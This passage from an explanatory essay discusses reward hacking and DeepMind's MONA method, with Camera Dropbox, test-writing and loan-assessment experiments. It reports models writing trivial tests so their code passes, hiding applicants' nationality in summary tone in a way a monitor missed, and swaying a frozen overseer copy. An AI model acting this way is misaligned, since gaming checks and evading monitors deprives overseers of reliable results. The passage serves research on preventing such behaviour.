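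Single images also lack context. *RefGlitch-Bench* (2026) gives the model an earlier frame from the same video for comparison, which improved detection of both artificial and real glitches. When the program chose this frame automatically, an unreliable choice could carry errors forward. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026) adds a second check. In one example, the system marked five stretches of a mountain scene as possible glitches, then queried and enlarged the images. It dismissed the first, an apparently floating character, as ordinary sliding. Such visual checks might catch a robot on a wall, but a frame in which a Doom monster does not fire looks like one from the real game.

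### MONA: removing the reward for setup

Detection is unnecessary if training never reinforces the setup steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use this idea to develop Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They call reward hacking *multi-step* if a policy gets a high return from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. Their definition covers faulty rewards as well as faulty simulators, and box surfing fits it.

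Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds up later rewards, MONA favours the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but must not base the judgement on what actually happens afterwards. A later payoff therefore cannot reinforce an earlier step unless the overseer foresaw and approved of where that step was leading.

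In Camera Dropbox, one of three test environments, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Each box earns 1 and each move costs 0.01. If the intended route takes 5 moves and the hack takes 14, the intended route earns 0.95 and the hack earns 1.86, so an ordinary optimiser chooses the hack.

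In this experiment, MONA's approval was the value of each position to a policy that behaves as intended. A move towards the hole leaves 4 moves to go and a value of 0.96, while a detour towards the camera leaves 6 moves and a value of 0.94. The comparison doesn't include the second box, and both moves carry the same 0.01 penalty, so the agent heads for the hole.

The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in tasks of two steps:

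- *Writing tests and then code.* The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, earned a small reward if they were valid and correct, and then earned a larger reward for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test with a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged.
- *Assessing loans.* The model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The correct answers matched nationality every time and matched the applicant's finances 70 per cent of the time. With 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an honest model could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training exceeded this by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, which a monitor did not detect.

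The model trained with MONA received the same rewards and learned neither hack. Its code scored lower on the model's own tests and higher on held-out tests. Its loan decisions scored about as high as possible without the hack, and they did not change when the researchers swapped the applicant's nationality.

### What MONA gives up

In these experiments, MONA lost only the reward that came from the hack. Elsewhere, it could rule out good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players at first but turned out to be brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think people can still detect and patch most reward hacking.

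The loss in performance depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value function of some expert policy, MONA's policy does at least as well as the expert from every state. When they added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent had to optimise over more than one step to complete the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without the hack at some intermediate horizon.

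The problem returns when approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each episode, and its result served as the approval. The model learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. This suggests that an overseer checking for simulator exploits should not judge an action by running it forward in the suspect simulator, because the overseer would then approve whatever the simulator overrates.

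Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the released code and results. In the published data for neural-network policies, ordinary training ended with 91.5 per cent reward hacking and 7.7 per cent intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0 per cent reward hacking and 99.9 per cent intended behaviour. Heath did not repeat this training at full scale. In new, much shorter runs, Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. The best run showed no hacking but only 11.9 per cent intended behaviour. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, and most configurations ran only once. Whether MONA works with a realistic overseer therefore remains open, even in this small grid.

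### Which of the cases MONA would prevent

Farquhar and colleagues did not test MONA on simulator exploits, so what follows is inference. Ten of the fifteen cases in the first table, including Q*bert and Doom, came from evolutionary search. A search that scores whole episodes has no per-step reward to cut off, so applying MONA would mean replacing the optimiser.

Box surfing is the clearest candidate for an exploit this check would catch, because a seeker benefits from fetching a box only when it later sees a hider. The researchers had not expected boxes to be useful in this way, so an overseer would probably have seen no point in parking one beside a locked ramp and would not have rewarded the seeker for doing so.

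If a policy-gradient agent played Q*bert under MONA, the points in the first level would still reinforce much of the setup, since they arrive immediately. The large reward that comes later could not reinforce the special order of moves, but the agent might still find that order by chance. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a hack can survive in this way when its setup earns reward on its own. In Doom, steering the model's memory away from a fireball is rewarded only some steps later, so an agent trained on single steps would probably not learn it, provided that the approval came from someone who knows the real game.

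The planners would have to look only one step ahead and rely on the overseer's judgement for anything later, much as the TwoRoom planner relied on a misleading distance. They would still pursue a false reward that arrived on the next step.

The brake and five-in-a-row exploits would still work even with a suitable optimiser, because a single action earns the whole reward. Camera Dropbox has a similar fault. If an episode began with the camera blocked and one box already in the hole, pushing in the second box would earn a reward of 1 immediately, and nothing in MONA's formula would offset that reward unless the overseer objected to that push. An overseer could also reject an enormous braking force, but a simple cap on the command would prevent it too.
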